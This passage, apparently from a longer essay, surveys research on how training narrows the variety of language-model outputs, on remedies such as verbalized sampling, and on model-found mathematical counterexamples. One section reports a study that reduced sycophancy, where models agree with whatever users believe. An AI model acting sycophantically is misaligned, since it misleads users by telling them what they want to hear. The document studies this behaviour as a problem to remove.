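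*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the first ideas of ten people were considerably more varied than those from ten separate sessions with a model. Giving each session a different persona increased the variety, and ordinary personas increased it more than deliberately creative ones did. The default model therefore seems to have a narrower range of ideas than a group of people, at least in brainstorming.

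### Which stage of training reduces variety

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They gave 13 of these models 15 kinds of task, generated 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Rewards for checked answers | Variety left |
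|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | -7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from step-by-step solutions by only two other models, and lost most of its variety while imitating them. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost more in preference training than the Think version did. In both versions, most of the loss came before raters' preferences could affect it directly. The same is true of Tulu, a model that Zhang and colleagues tested on poems. Its diversity score fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training.

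*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites other research finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and preference training removes it. The choice of training examples may explain why findings differ. The paper also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. Raters' preference for familiar text is probably one of several causes of mode collapse, and not always the largest.

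Training reduced variety partly by removing wrong answers, but it also made correct answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring variety among correct answers only. Less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on one programming test, compared with 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics problems and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions.

The trained models wrote better but less varied stories than the base model. In comparisons judged by a language model, stories from the Think and Instruct versions beat the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. But a set of 16 stories from the base model was as varied as about seven completely different stories, while a set of 16 from either trained version was only as varied as two or three. The trained models may therefore suit someone who wants one good story better than an editor who wants 16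 different plots.

The RL-Zero version kept nearly all its variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. It also solved only 50 to 61 per cent of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

### Getting variety from a trained model

Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, which they call verbalized sampling. A user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. Even if the model gives the most typical reply, that reply contains a range of jokes rather than only the most typical one.

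One model repeatedly wrote about a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold when asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised diversity scores to 1.6–2.1 times those from direct requests. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

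| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93 per cent of the possibilities when asked only for the answers and 87 per cent when also asked for their probabilities.

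Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that rise could be due to chance. Rewording seems to make a model use its most common idea less often, but there is little evidence that it produces many new ones.

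Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but their experiment showed only that variety did not return when a model skipped its written reasoning. They didn't try verbalized sampling, which recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in Zhang and colleagues' test of Tulu, compared with a quarter for direct requests. Training therefore leaves some of the range in place but makes it harder to reach, whereas a firm that rejects a human template loses that person's ideas altogether.

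Developers could also train for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that rewards varied answers only if they are also good, so a model can't earn the reward with nonsense. The extra variety depends on a marker in the prompt, which a developer could include for brainstorming and leave out when a task has one right answer.

### Predictable conduct and predictable ideas

A developer may want a model's conduct to be predictable, so that it keeps to its rules and has the same character whoever is using it. If the model's content is also predictable, it offers the same ideas each time, which is useful for a question about a capital city but not for a request for ten research proposals. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should avoid dangerous doses but can still offer a wide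 range of treatments.

Verbalized sampling is evidence that the content of a model's answers can vary without a change in its conduct. It uses the same trained model with a different prompt, and Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested how reducing sycophancy affects a model's creativity. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, which makes its conduct less consistent because two people with opposite opinions get opposite answers. The researchers told two small models, Llama and Qwen, to be sycophantic, collected 400 of the replies, and trained each model not to give such replies to ordinary prompts.

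After the training, Llama agreed with users' stated opinions 49 per cent of the time on average, down from 90 per cent, and Qwen did so 77 per cent of the time, down from 91. An automatic judge, trained to predict which stories Reddit users would upvote, preferred the retrained models' stories to the originals' in 88 per cent of comparisons for Llama and 70 per cent for Qwen. Llama's stories also overlapped less with one another. More consistent behaviour therefore went with better and more varied writing.

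The improvement was smaller on another writing test, where Llama's score rose from 40.2 to 42.0 and Qwen's from 31.1 to 34.2. Ling and colleagues also say they have not shown that less sycophancy caused the improvement. When they used the same procedure to target safety, the judge preferred the changed model 57 per cent of the time for Llama but only 29 per cent for Qwen. Changing a model's behaviour can evidently help or harm its writing, depending on the behaviour and the model.

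Training a model to stay in character can narrow its range. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) had models play many different people and compared their behaviour with that of real people. After one model was trained further in playing characters, the share of the human range it covered fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Following character instructions loosely did not help either, since a model that barely followed them covered only 0.06.

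These experiments suggest that a developer can keep an AI's conduct steady without making its ideas uniform, but that ordinary training doesn't reliably do so. Few researchers have varied one while holding the other fixed, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls how to make AI safe without making it uniform "understudied".

### New mathematics from trained models

A mathematical result suggests that training has not left language models with only familiar ideas. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

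A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed two months later. The conjecture, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to find a three-dimensional map for which this is false, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

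These results show that a trained model can produce a new idea. They don't show that training leaves the range of ideas intact, because a single success doesn't show how varied the other answers were. People also chose the problems. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

Both problems also have answers that experts or software can check. Confirming the Jacobian counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. In people, loose association is useful only if someone then discards the bad ideas, and in mathematics experts or software can do this for a model.

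### What repeated attempts can add

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right idea, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With an automatic checker, nobody has to read the failed attempts.

Mode collapse can greatly increase the number of attempts needed to find an unusual answer. Suppose the base model gives a familiar answer half the time and otherwise picks one of 500 unusual answers, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If all the answers seem equally useful in training and γ is 3, the probability of any particular unusual answer falls to about 1 in 125 million. A 95% chance of finding it would then take about 375 million attempts. If training instead rewards the unusual answer for being correct, the factor e^(u/β) raises its probability. This may be one reason why models can be inventive in mathematics but often reuse names such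 as Elara in their stories.

The Olmo models show the drawback of repetition on a smaller scale. On a programming test, Think solved 87.7 per cent of problems at the first attempt and Instruct 81.2 per cent. With 16 attempts, Instruct overtook Think, by 98.2 to 95.7 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues explain that Think's extra attempts tended to repeat the same solutions. A firm that can check the results may therefore do better searching with Instruct, even though it is less reliable on a single attempt.

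Search also needs good proposals. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Fable must have been much more likely than a random search to propose the right kind of map.

When no checker is available, a common substitute is to use the model's most frequent answer. This works when correct answers agree and wrong ones differ from each other. On school mathematics, it raised the base Olmo model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were already nearly identical. On questions about popular misconceptions, it made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. This method also discards any new idea that appears only once in a thousand answers.

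Someone has to judge which unusual novels, business plans or philosophical arguments are good. Reward models and other automatic judges are least reliable when several answers are about equally good or people disagree about them, which is common with original work. As with trial runs of emulations, making more attempts doesn't correct a judge's bias toward the familiar. Human readers can do better, but reading 3,000 plot outlines at two minutes each would take 100 hours.
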